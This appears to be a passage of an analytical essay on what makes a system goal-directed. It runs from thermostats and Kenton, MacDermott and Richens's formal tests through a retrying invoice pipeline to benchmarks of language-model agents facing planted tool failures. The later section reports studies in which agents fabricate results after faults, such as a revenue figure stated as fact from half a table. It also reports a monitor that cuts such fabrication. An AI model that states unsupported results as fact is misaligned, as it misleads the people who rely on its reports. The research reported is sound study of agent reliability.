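The test gives a less clear result for a thermostat. Turning the dial from 20 to 15 stops the heating immediately, with no retraining. The heating depends on whether a warmer room is still the goal, so the thermostat seems to pass.

One could fairly reply that the dial changes the thermostat's setting directly, whereas the experimenter changes only what the rat has learned about the food. But this reply compares what goes on inside the rat and the thermostat, and the test was supposed to rely on behaviour.

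Dickinson's other requirement, that the action should depend on whether it still produces the reward, excludes the thermostat more clearly. If the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha considers this too strict for animals, because a creature might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out which of its actions causes what. If he is right, the requirement also excludes some animals that have goals.

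### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use a similar idea to define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing actions if those actions affected the world differently. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

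$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

against 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose that the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the opposite way three times in four. Trying to go right then gives a chance of 0.30 and trying to go left gives 0.70. A mouse that knows about the ice should switch to the left. It should also switch if someone usually puts the cheese in the left-hand square instead. If it does switch, its movements depend on their consequences, and its success was not an accident.

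A thermostat fails this test. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat does not adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to a change in what actions do, but the finished program usually does not, because its learning has stopped.

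The route-planning robot also fails if somebody reverses its motors. It calculates that it should go right, goes left, measures its new position and again calculates that it should go right. It fails because its model of its own wheels is fixed and now wrong, even though its model of the floor is excellent.

Either machine could pass with a small addition. The robot could compare each command with the movement that follows and correct its model of the wheels. The thermostat could follow the rule "if the room has got colder after an hour of the heating signal, swap the two signals". It would then keep working if its wires were crossed, without any planning. Adapting therefore does not require planning, and the original robot shows that a machine can also plan without adapting. Kenton and colleagues' test is a good way to detect whether a system's behaviour depends on the effects of its actions,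 but it does not test for planning.

The test also requires that the system be aware of the change. The mouse might learn about the ice over many trials, and somebody could tell a person about it. It is less clear what counts as telling a machine. If an engineer corrects the robot's model of its wheels, the robot reaches the dock from every tile on the floor. If a mechanic swaps the thermostat's wires, the thermostat also works again. It seems natural to say that the engineer informed the robot and the mechanic repaired the thermostat. The best reason for this distinction is probably that the robot uses one corrected fact to work out many different movements.

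### Scoring behaviour against a goal

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure is how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random.

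A supposed goal is not enough to predict how often a clumsy or inattentive system will succeed, so MacDermott and colleagues make one prediction for each possible level of success. Each prediction is the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so it assumes nothing else about the system. The score comes from the prediction that best fits the system's actual behaviour.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives the correct direction a probability of 0.8, and a random guess gives it 0.5. The score is the average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

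$$0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

This measure adds three things to the tests above. It gives partial credit, which a marksman with shaky hands could not get under Sommerhoff's definition. It lets an observer compare possible goals by scoring the same behaviour against each. And it gives a score of zero for any goal the system's choices cannot affect.

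The thermostat shows the value of the last property and a weakness of the measure. If the heat pump is disconnected, the signals no longer affect the temperature, so the score for keeping the room at 20 degrees is zero, even if the signals are sensible. But if the wires are crossed, every signal drives the temperature the wrong way, and the score is as high as when the thermostat works, because behaviour that reliably defeats a goal is as predictable from the goal as behaviour that reliably achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues mention this and suggest a negative score for systems that do worse than chance.

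The measure does not separate thermostats from planners. From B1, with the upper door shut, the robot has to make six moves, and each time only one of the four directions keeps it on the quickest route. Choosing that direction every time scores $6\ln 4$, or about 8.3. A thermostat that chooses the right one of its two signals at twelve checks in a row scores $12\ln 2$, which is the same. MacDermott and colleagues say that larger decision problems allow higher scores because they provide more evidence that the behaviour is not random. A high total can therefore come from a few difficult decisions or many easy ones.

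Someone also has to choose which goals to consider. If cheese is equally often on the left and right, a mouse that always goes left scores zero for the goal of getting cheese but gets the maximum score for the goal of being on the left. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That conclusion seems too strong, because anyone can check the result once the observer has chosen what to test, as with directive correlation.

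### A model in every competent agent

Another way to separate the two kinds of machine is to ask whether behaviour can be so flexible that only a planner could produce it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) come close to showing that it can be in *General agents contain world models*, where they prove that an agent competent at enough goals with many steps must contain a predictive model of its surroundings.

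The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two possible actions. The agent can see the state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one tile and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth *n* if, for each goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate. The original theorem also assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

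Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. If *n* is greater than 1, Richens and colleagues can work out an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, if *P* is 0.8 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for an agent competent up to depth 11, and at most 0.06 for one competent up to depth 101.

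The method is to give the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot on a slippery tile succeeds in moving right with probability 0.8. It has to make ten attempts, returning to the tile after each. It can achieve its goal either by first flashing a blue light and then succeeding at most *r* times, or by first flashing a red light and then succeeding more than *r* times. The chance of at most seven successes is 0.32, and the chance of at most eight is 0.62, so a robot that makes the best choice flashes red when *r* is 7 and blue when *r* is 8. An observer who sees the value of *r* at which the robot switches can infer, without watching any attempts, that it succeeds about eight times in ten.

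Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if all its goals concern only the next step. A thermostat is close to this case because at each moment it only has to push the temperature in the right direction. They present their result as an improvement on Conant and Ashby's theorem, whose "model" could be a single response that a regulator gives in every situation.

A test of the method used an agent in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered a model with a low average error, which fell as the agent became competent at deeper goals.

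But the theorem doesn't show that enough plasticity requires a model, because it is about agents that can pursue many different targets, and plasticity concerns a single target set. If the dock were the only target, a list with one arrow for each tile would guide the robot there from anywhere on the floor, even though the list wouldn't show how slippery any tile was.

The theorem also does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to worlds they cannot fully observe, provided that the failure rate is below one half. His proof uses the fact that the goals have no deadline. Without a deadline, an agent that wanders at random will eventually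 return to the slippery tile as often as it needs to, so it can do as well as possible by making the right bet at the start and then moving without a plan.

### Lookup tables and deadlines

A very large lookup table is the usual counterexample to the idea that flexible behaviour requires planning. Richens and colleagues define an agent as anything that assigns an action to each combination of a goal and what has happened so far, so a table that listed the right action for every combination would qualify. Their theorem would still hold, because an observer could recover the probabilities from the table's entries just as from the robot's lights. But the table would contain a model without planning, since choosing an action only requires looking up an entry.

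Altair recognised that the difficulty is the table's size. Cifuentes gives formulas for how fast the number of goals grows with their depth. The figures below apply these formulas to a world with two states and two actions, and show the rate of growth rather than exact counts.

| Depth | All goals | Goals that offer at most two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 | 256 |
| 2 | About $10^{77}$ | 65,536 |
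| 3 | About $10^{1233}$ | About 17 million |

Nobody could build a table for all the goals of depth 3, even in this world. An agent competent at all of them would have to work out at least some of its actions, so its size and behaviour together would be good evidence that it wasn't using a lookup table. But Cifuentes also shows that goals with at most two alternatives are enough to recover the model, and that the number of such goals his proof needs grows only in proportion to the depth. A fairly short table could therefore also contain a model.

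A table covering the robot's detours would similarly need a separate list of arrows for each arrangement of open and shut doors. With twenty doors, that is $2^{20}$ lists, or about a million, which is feasible. If each of a hundred tiles could be either clear or blocked, the table would need about $10^{30}$ lists, too many to store.

Ruling out a table does not prove that the robot plans, because a short rule may produce the same behaviour. Under one such rule, a robot heads straight for the dock until it meets an obstacle, follows the edge all the way round while recording the point nearest to the dock, returns to that point and then heads for the dock again. Engineers have proved that a robot following this kind of rule will reach any reachable goal on a flat floor with a limited number of obstacles. It gets around blocked paths and moves away from the dock when it has to. Its behaviour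 looks planned, as the *Portia* spider's detours do, although it needs no map and never compares two routes.

The rule wastes time. If the robot at B1 has only six moves to reach the dock, it does not have time to go all the way round an obstacle first. A robot that chose each direction at random would have one chance in 4,096 of making the right six moves. A deadline therefore makes a detour much better evidence of planning, especially if the observer keeps changing the obstacles so that the robot cannot have learned the route. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for taking too long might also make his version of the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be one of the best ways to achieve a goal.

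## A pipeline that repeats failed steps

A program can recover from many failures by repeating the failed step, without a map like the robot's. Suppose a company uses a pipeline, a program that carries out fixed steps in order, to record the date, supplier and total of every invoice it receives in a database. The pipeline fetches an invoice, has a language model extract the three facts, checks the result against a schema (a list of the fields a record must have and the form each must take) and stores it. The target set contains every state in which the database holds a valid record of the invoice.

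Without a way to recover from failures, the pipeline reaches the target only if every step works the first time. If the model's provider is too busy to answer, the program stops and the invoice never reaches the database. Engineers have several standard remedies, each with a different effect.

### Trying again after a wait

The simplest remedy is a blind retry, which sends the same request again without using information about why it failed. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, an Amazon Builders' Library guide for software engineers, recommends retries for partial failures, in which only some requests fail, and transient failures, which last a short time.

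Suppose each attempt at extraction works 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

$$1 - 0.4^n,$$

which is 93.6 per cent for three attempts. But now suppose that a fifth of the invoices are scanned images, and the model can read only text. These fail every time, so the overall chance is $0.8(1-0.4^n)$. That is about 75 per cent for three attempts, and no number of attempts takes it above 80.

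| Attempts | Success with no scans | Success if a fifth are scans | Chance that one more attempt works, if all of these failed and a fifth are scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 37% |
| 2 | 84% | 67.2% | 23% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 74.9% | 12% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 79.2% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 79.99% | 0.03% |

The last column falls because each failure makes it more likely that the invoice is a scan. After three failures the probability is $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.064)$, or about 80 per cent.

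Real attempts are rarely independent. If the provider is down for a minute, three attempts within a second will all fail. Programs therefore usually wait between attempts and double the wait each time, which engineers call exponential backoff. If the first wait is one second, three attempts span 3 seconds and seven attempts span 63 seconds, which is long enough to outlast the one-minute outage.

A blind retry makes the pipeline persistent against short failures, but not plastic. Directive correlation requires a response that varies to suit the circumstance, and the response and circumstance must share a cause, which here is whatever went wrong. A busy server needs the same request later, a scan needs a different tool, and a badly formatted date needs a correction. The pipeline sends the same request in all three cases, like the gun that always pointed at place 3, and succeeds when repeating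 the request happens to be the right response.

The pipeline does respond to failure, since it resends the request after a failure and moves on after a success. An observer who recorded only whether each attempt failed could therefore find that the pipeline's responses matched its circumstances, at least while every failure was transient. The match disappears once the observer also records why each attempt failed.

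Some programs distinguish between causes of failure in a limited way. Sample code from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, retries if the server has received too many requests or a connection has timed out, and stops on any other error. If the invoice pipeline could recognise a scan from its first error and stop, then with a limit of three attempts, the average number per invoice would fall from 1.85 to 1.45. The success rate would still be about 75 per cent, because the pipeline still could not read scans.

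It can be hard to tell which errors are permanent. HTTP, the protocol that web programs use to communicate, distinguishes client errors, where the request is at fault, from server errors. Amazon Builders' Library says that repeating the same request after a client error is useless, but also that it can succeed moments later, once a recent change has reached every copy of the data. "Too many requests" is officially a client error, but the AWS code does retry it.

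### When retries do the damage

Retries can also keep a failure going. Suppose the provider's server answers up to 100 requests a second on time, but answers all of them too late if it receives more. It normally receives 60. A brief surge takes it over 100, so every request fails, and the clients send each one three times. When the surge ends, the server still receives 180 requests a second and stays overloaded. Without retries, the load would have dropped back to 60 and the server would have recovered.

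The server and its clients together therefore have two attractors, one where everything works and one where nothing does, and the retries create the second. Engineers call this second state a metastable failure. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises setting a maximum number of retries or a maximum time to avoid the backlogs that cause it. In this example, a limit of three attempts is still too high. Amazon also gives each client an allowance of retries, after which the client can retry only at a fixed rate. If those rates add up to 30 retries a second, the load falls to 90 requests a second and the server recovers.

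Retries at several layers multiply. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a request that passes through five layers of services before reaching a database. If each layer tries three times, the database can receive $3^5 = 243$ times its normal load. Each layer is persistent on its own, but together their retries make the database unlikely to recover.

A retry can also repeat a step that has already succeeded. If the database stores a record but the confirmation is lost, the pipeline stores the record again, and the company may pay the invoice twice. Russell's first mark of directive activity was that action stops when the animal or tissue reaches its goal. The pipeline stops only when the confirmation arrives, which usually but not always happens once the record is stored. Engineers solve this by making the operation idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it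 once. For example, the database could allow only one record for each invoice number.

### Saving progress

Blind retries don't help if the pipeline's own machine loses power, because the program that would retry the step has stopped too. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the program's state, lets it continue from where it stopped. LangGraph, LangChain's software for running multi-step programs, can save a checkpoint after each step. According to LangChain, an interrupted program can resume from its last recorded state even a week later.

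The benefit grows quickly with the number of steps. Let *p* be the chance that a step finishes without a crash. On average, a pipeline of *n* steps has to run

$$\frac{n}{p} \text{ steps with checkpoints, and } \frac{p^{-n}-1}{1-p} \text{ without them.}$$

If *p* is 0.9, the four-step pipeline runs an average of 4.4 steps with checkpoints and 5.2 without. A 50-step pipeline runs an average of about 56 with checkpoints and about 1,900 without.

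Checkpoints also add equifinality. A run can now begin with nothing done, with the invoice fetched or with the data extracted, and end with the same record. If plasticity includes starting from different points, this is a small amount of plasticity, although the steps that remain from each point are always the same.

But checkpoints preserve mistakes too. If the supplier's website returned a login page instead of the invoice, the checkpoint contains the login page, and every later run begins from it, even though starting over might have worked. LangGraph lets people edit the saved state or go back to an earlier checkpoint, but somebody has to notice the mistake first.

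LangChain warns that a run that crashes before its first checkpoint is safely saved looks exactly like one that never started. The pipeline then has no record that there was an invoice to process.

### A second model

A fallback is another model or tool that takes over when the first one fails. Pydantic's *Retries*, part of the documentation for a framework for building programs that use language models, distinguishes a fallback from a retry because a fallback never repeats the request to the same model.

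Suppose the second model can read half of the scans as well as all the ordinary invoices, and also answers 60 per cent of the time. The pipeline makes up to three attempts with the first model and then three with the second, so its chance of success is

$$0.8(1-0.4^6) + 0.1(1-0.4^3) \approx 0.89.$$

Six attempts with the first model alone would give just under 0.80. The improvement comes from the second route, so the pipeline is now plastic in William James's sense of reaching a fixed end by varying means.

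The pipeline has only two routes, though, and always tries them in the same order. It switches to the second model after three failures, whether the first was busy or couldn't read the invoice. The calculation also assumes that the two models fail independently, but if they run in the same data centre, a power cut could stop both.

### Sending back the error

A retry is more informative when the program tells the model what was wrong with its answer. Instructor's *Validation and Reasking*, which describes a library for getting structured data from language models, says that what people call "self-critique" in AI can be viewed as validation errors with clear messages. In Pydantic's version, the program sends the model the error with an instruction to fix it and try again.

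Suppose the schema requires dates in the form 2026-04-03, but the model returns "3 April 2026". A blind retry may well produce the same answer, since the request has not changed. An error message about the format lets the model correct the date. If the supplier's name is missing instead, the model gets a different message and needs to make a different correction. When the model makes the right correction each time, its response is directively correlated with the error, over the range of errors that the checker can describe.

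Pydantic's own example shows how hard this is to establish from a single run. A program looks up a user called John, and the lookup tool returns an error message requesting the full name. The program then looks up John Doe, and the tool returns his user number, 123. The example uses a short script in place of a language model, and the script sends "John Doe" whenever the conversation contains three messages, whatever their content. It would have sent the same name if the error message had requested an email address, so the second lookup only looks like a correction guided by the message. To tell a correction from a fixed sequence, an observer has to change the error message and see whether the next request changes too.

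### Where the target is

The error messages guide the model towards whatever the checker accepts, so the pipeline's effective target is a record that passes the check, whether or not it is correct. If the model misreads a total of 1,430 as 1,340, the record passes and nothing triggers a retry. If an invoice has no date but the schema requires one, the model may make one up. Pydantic's documentation mentions a related problem, where a rule that always requires text would push a model to produce filler when it has finished its work and has nothing to add. Programmers can avoid this by allowing an empty answer.

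Changing the checker is a good way to confirm that it holds the target. Suppose an engineer changes the schema to require totals in cents but leaves the original request to the model unchanged. A pipeline that sends errors back to the model will soon produce totals in cents and recover from disturbances as before, so it is retargetable in Flint's sense. If the pipeline only retried blindly, almost every invoice would fail, because the model would get no information about the new requirement. The checker can therefore define success without being able to guide the rest of the pipeline towards it.

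### What a retry limit does to the basin

If the pipeline has a retry limit, its state includes the number of attempts left. For an invoice that the first model can read, the chance of reaching the target is 93.6 per cent with three attempts left, 84 with two, 60 with one and zero with none. The basin of attraction therefore has no sharp edge until the attempts run out. When they do, the pipeline enters a second attractor, in which it has marked the job as failed and does nothing more.

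Without a limit, every readable invoice would eventually get through, but the pipeline would keep retrying a scan that neither model could read forever. The limit makes the basin smaller, but it also ensures that the pipeline stops retrying unreadable scans.

How much the retry limit shrinks the basin depends on how the software counts retries. In Pydantic, a limit of three retries allows four attempts rather than three, which raises the chance of success for a readable invoice from 93.6 to 97.4 per cent. Each tool's count also resets whenever that tool succeeds, so a tool that alternately fails and succeeds can fail many times under a limit of one. If a model repeatedly calls nonexistent tools, using a different name each time, each name gets its own allowance.

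### A controller that keeps checking

Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Its controllers repeatedly compare the actual state of the cluster with a state that someone has declared, and act to reduce the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, with the declared state corresponding to the setting on the dial. For example, one built-in controller has the cluster start programs until a job is complete and then marks the job as finished.

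That controller would do nothing if somebody deleted the invoice's record a month later, because it monitors jobs, and the job did finish. But Kubernetes lets users write their own controllers, so the company could write one that compares the list of invoices received with the records in the database every hour and starts the pipeline for each missing record. This would replace the deleted record. It would also find the invoice that disappeared in a crash before the first checkpoint, if the list of invoices survived.

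Retries and fallbacks respond to a failure when it happens, whereas the controller responds to any gap between two lists, whatever caused it, so the system remains persistent after reaching the target. A thermostat does the same when someone opens a window in an already warm room.

The controller also partly cancels the retry limit. Suppose it gives the original pipeline, with its single model, three new attempts every hour. A readable invoice then has a 99.6 per cent chance of getting through within two rounds. But if 200 of 1,000 invoices are scans, they will cause $200 \times 3 \times 24 = 14{,}400$ useless attempts a day. The controller needs some way to recognise these cases and hand them to a person.

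According to the Kubernetes documentation, a cluster may never reach a stable state, because work keeps arriving and things keep failing. This does not matter as long as the controllers can still make useful changes. The company's database never settles either. Its target is easier to describe as a match between the two lists, because that target stays the same while both lists grow.

### Counting the engineers

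When the pipeline fails to process a scan, an alert goes to an engineer, who reads the invoice and adds a tool that turns images into text. If engineers eventually deal with nine-tenths of the invoices that the single-model pipeline fails to process in three attempts, the success rate rises from about 75 per cent to 97.5 per cent. The ceiling of 80 per cent applied to the pipeline alone. If the system includes the engineers, a scan is a perturbation that the system can usually overcome.

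The wider boundary can also change what counts as the target. Suppose an engineer removes the rule that every invoice must have a date. If the system includes only the software, this gives the pipeline a different target set. But if it includes the whole company, the target may always have been to pay suppliers, and the engineer has found another way to reach it.

Counting the engineers as part of the system makes the criteria too easy to satisfy. Companies repair nearly all the software they depend on, so almost any program would be persistent and plastic. Kenton and colleagues' thermostat similarly counted as an agent only together with its designers. One way to find out what the pipeline itself contributes is to disturb it and see what happens before anybody reads the alert. The time scale helps to set the boundary, since the retries act within seconds, the controller within an hour and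 the engineers over days.

### Drexler's services and Flint's classification

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a task of limited scope and duration, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. His example is a translation system whose only goal is to translate the sentence it receives. However intelligent it was, it would gain nothing from acquiring resources or protecting itself. He argues that monitoring and upgrading these services are also limited tasks, which other services can perform. LessWrong, the forum where Flint's essay appeared, defines such a service as one that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time.

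The pipeline with a retry limit meets this definition. The controller is harder to classify because each hourly comparison is a small, bounded task, but the loop that makes the database persistent has no end. A series of bounded tasks can therefore pursue the same target indefinitely. The same would be true if automated services monitored the pipeline and rewrote it when it failed, as the engineers do.

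Drexler recognises this possibility. He says that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and that interacting services could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. But he objects to drawing a boundary round a set of agents and treating the set as a single agent, because an outsider can deal with one member or with its competitor. This is a good reason not to assume that the set makes decisions as a unit, but we can still test whether the whole is persistent, since that test requires only a disturbance and a result. Drexler himself uses "tropisms" for tendencies, such as self-preservation, that many local incentives can produce in a large system without any agent planning them.

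Drawing on Drexler's work, Flint claimed that the set of optimizing systems is smaller than the set of AI services but larger than the set of goal-directed agents. A network that identifies faces by processing each picture once is a service but not an optimizing system, while a robot with the goal of moving a ball to a particular place belongs to all three sets. Flint's example of an optimizing system that is not an agent is a tree. But a tree is not an AI service, so his claim works only if it is restricted to AI systems.

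| Version of the pipeline | Bounded service? | Optimizing system? | Goal-directed agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Yes | No | No |
| Blind retry with a limit | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Checkpoints and a fallback added | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error messages added | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Controller added | Only for one comparison at a time | Yes | Probably not |
| Engineers included | No | Yes | It contains some |

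A few lines of code that repeat a failed request are enough to move the pipeline from the first row to the second, so it takes little to be an optimizing system. The controller's row is also a problem for Flint's ordering, because if a service has to be bounded, the pipeline with a controller is an optimizing system but not a service. His ordering is easier to defend if "AI service" means any AI system, as his examples suggest.

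The last column is less certain because Flint gives no exact test for agents. Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, and this supports the two answers of "probably not". Suppose a fault makes the command for storing a record delete the supplier's other records instead. An hour later, the controller would find more records missing and issue the same command for each of them. An engineer who saw this would adapt by switching the controller off.

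## A language-model agent that changes its plan after failure

A language-model agent decides what to do after a failure during the task, whereas the invoice pipeline's engineers decided this in advance for each kind of failure. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model. The scaffold sends the model a task and a list of tools. It then repeatedly runs whichever tool the model selects, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step, until the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit.

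### One task with a broken tool

Suppose a manager asks an agent how much the company paid a certain paper mill between July and September. The agent can use the company's accounting service, its payments database and a folder of bank statements. A short program, the checker, tests every answer before the manager sees it. The run might go like this:

1. The agent asks the accounting service for the total, and the service refuses access.
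2. The model's next message says that repeating the request won't help, and proposes adding up the payments in the database.
3. The database returns six payments, of €1,200, €800, €1,500, €900, €1,600 and €1,000. The agent adds them up and gets €7,000.
4. The agent opens the bank statements, finds the same six payments and answers "€7,000".
5. The checker adds up the rows that the database returned, gets the same total and passes the answer.

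Step 2 is replanning rather than a blind retry, because the model responds to the error by choosing a new sequence of steps to the same target instead of sending the refused request again.

The agent shows plasticity by changing its route at step 2. The run is also equifinal if the agent would have reached €7,000 with a working accounting service, or with a broken database. Everything the agent does after the refusal counts as persistence. This includes step 4, which would have revealed a payment missing from the database.

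| | Equifinality | Plasticity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Works out the total from whichever source is available | Chooses the database after the refusal | Proposes another step instead of giving up |
| Scaffold | Offers several sources for the same total | Passes the refusal on to the model | Keeps asking for the next step |
| Checker | | Says what is wrong with an answer | Sends wrong answers back |

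If the scaffold allowed only one step, the run would end at the refusal. If the accounting service were the only tool, even an excellent model could not find another route.

One successful run proves little, so researchers make tools fail on purpose and count how often agents recover.

### Recovering from planted faults

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made one tool fail at a chosen point. Temporary faults, such as a locked database, cleared on half of the retries. Lasting faults never cleared, but every task had another route to the answer. Kaynar and colleagues graded each run as correct, as an honest failure that gave no result, or as a fabrication that stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

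Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered correctly in 46 per cent and fabricated in 17 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, recovered in 19 per cent of its runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 68 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 63 per cent but fabricated more than three times as often as DeepSeek-V4. The type of fault also made a large difference.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
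|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returns malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Tool takes too long | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Tool refuses permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In nearly a third of the runs in the first row, the fault never occurred or changed nothing, so the figure probably understates how misleading incomplete data is. In one run, a tool returned half of the rows, and the agent reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750.

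A system can compensate for a disturbance only if some sign of the disturbance reaches it. These agents are like a thermostat with a candle under its sensor, because half a table of payments looks like a complete, shorter table. In 91 per cent of runs where a call returned incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the call no more than once. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning that the models produce before each action, the rate of correct recovery stayed the same, but fabrications rose from 17 to 26 per cent. This suggests that the reasoning helped the agents to notice bad data but not to find the right answer.

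Mazumder and Lia (2026) found a similar division in *AgentCheck*. Adding retries to the weakest of their five agents raised its success rate after timeouts from as little as 30 per cent to 100 per cent. But when a tool returned out-of-date values, the agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy they added.

Neither result shows whether an agent that recovers has replanned or has merely tried tools until one worked. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, designed a set of tests called ToolMaze to tell these apart. They listed every valid route through each task beforehand. In tasks with interchangeable tools, whichever tool the agent picks first is the one that fails, so the agent can't avoid the fault by luck. They then compare the number of calls after the fault, *c*, with the smallest number that would have been enough, *c\**. For a successful run,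 the recovery cost is

$$1 - \frac{c^*}{c}.$$

An agent that needed four calls and made ten has a cost of 0.6. An agent that fails has a cost of 1.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from 2026 on 400 tasks, with faults that were either obvious, such as an error message, or hidden, such as a negative number of items in stock. Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 per cent. The table shows the results with faults, with and without a prompt that warned that tools might fail and explained what to do.

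| Model | Obvious, temporary | Obvious, lasting | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| The same, with a warning | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| The same, with a warning | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

So newer models still failed at most of the hidden faults, though these results don't cover the strongest models of autumn 2026. Kaynar and colleagues used one of those, Claude Opus 5.5, only to grade the answers. The ranking of the models is less reliable than the comparison of each model with itself, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tasks and also took the top two places.

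Larger models recover better, but only slightly. Among the six models whose size is public, a tenfold increase in size went with 18 percentage points more success on undisturbed tasks but only 5 points more recovery. Six models from several developers are a small sample for estimating this trend.

### How much the scaffold contributes

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) put the same two models into three scaffolds to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. They based the mix of planted faults on 13,824 failures reported in public software projects. About 91 per cent of those failures were permanent, so most of the planted faults were too. With these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.1 out of 10 to 3.2. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its score than the 20-billion-parameter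 one, although the data do not rule out a modest difference.

One scaffold makes a new plan in every round, and after a failure it usually switched to another tool. The other two, from LangChain and OpenAI, stop as soon as the model replies in plain text, and after a failure they exited the loop more often than they retried. The tool switching therefore came at least partly from the scaffold.

But switching tools did not produce better results. LangChain's scaffold lost the least quality, and the scaffold that kept switching lost almost a point more. The switching scaffold also made more calls and so encountered more faults, about nine per run compared with two for LangChain's. Iannillo and colleagues regard the scaffold's effect on quality as suggestive, which seems right.

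Even the position of an error message can affect how a model responds. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's output, where errors usually appear, five of six medium-sized models repeated the call in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one never did. In a second condition, the program running the model repeated the error in a new user message, with an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop. This raised success on ToolMaze's obvious faults by 14 points for small models and 11 for larger ones, but made no measurable difference on another set of tasks, which included silently corrupted data.

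The added sentence is an instruction to the model, so the model does less of the diagnosis itself. An observer who saw only the agent's behaviour could not tell this, and the agent would look more plastic even though the model was the same.

A monitor can also make an agent more persistent. Kaynar and colleagues monitored their agents with a stronger language model, which intervened during a run after a tool had failed, and with code that compared the final answer with the tools' output. The monitor could send the answer back once for revision. Correct recoveries rose from 46 to 56 per cent, and fabrications fell from 17 to 11 per cent.

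### Abilities that agents do not use

A warning in the prompt raised Gemini's success with hidden, temporary faults from 7 to 43 per cent. The warning contained no facts about any particular fault, so the model must have been able to detect many of them already. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treat this kind of gap as the thing to measure. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and score it as

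$$\frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with the model's abilities} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model measures well enough to reach 17, and its towers average 16.5. It then gains 1.5 of the 2 centimetres that its skill allows over random choice, so its score is $1.5/2 = 0.75$. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it does the best it can, which is the main difference from MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

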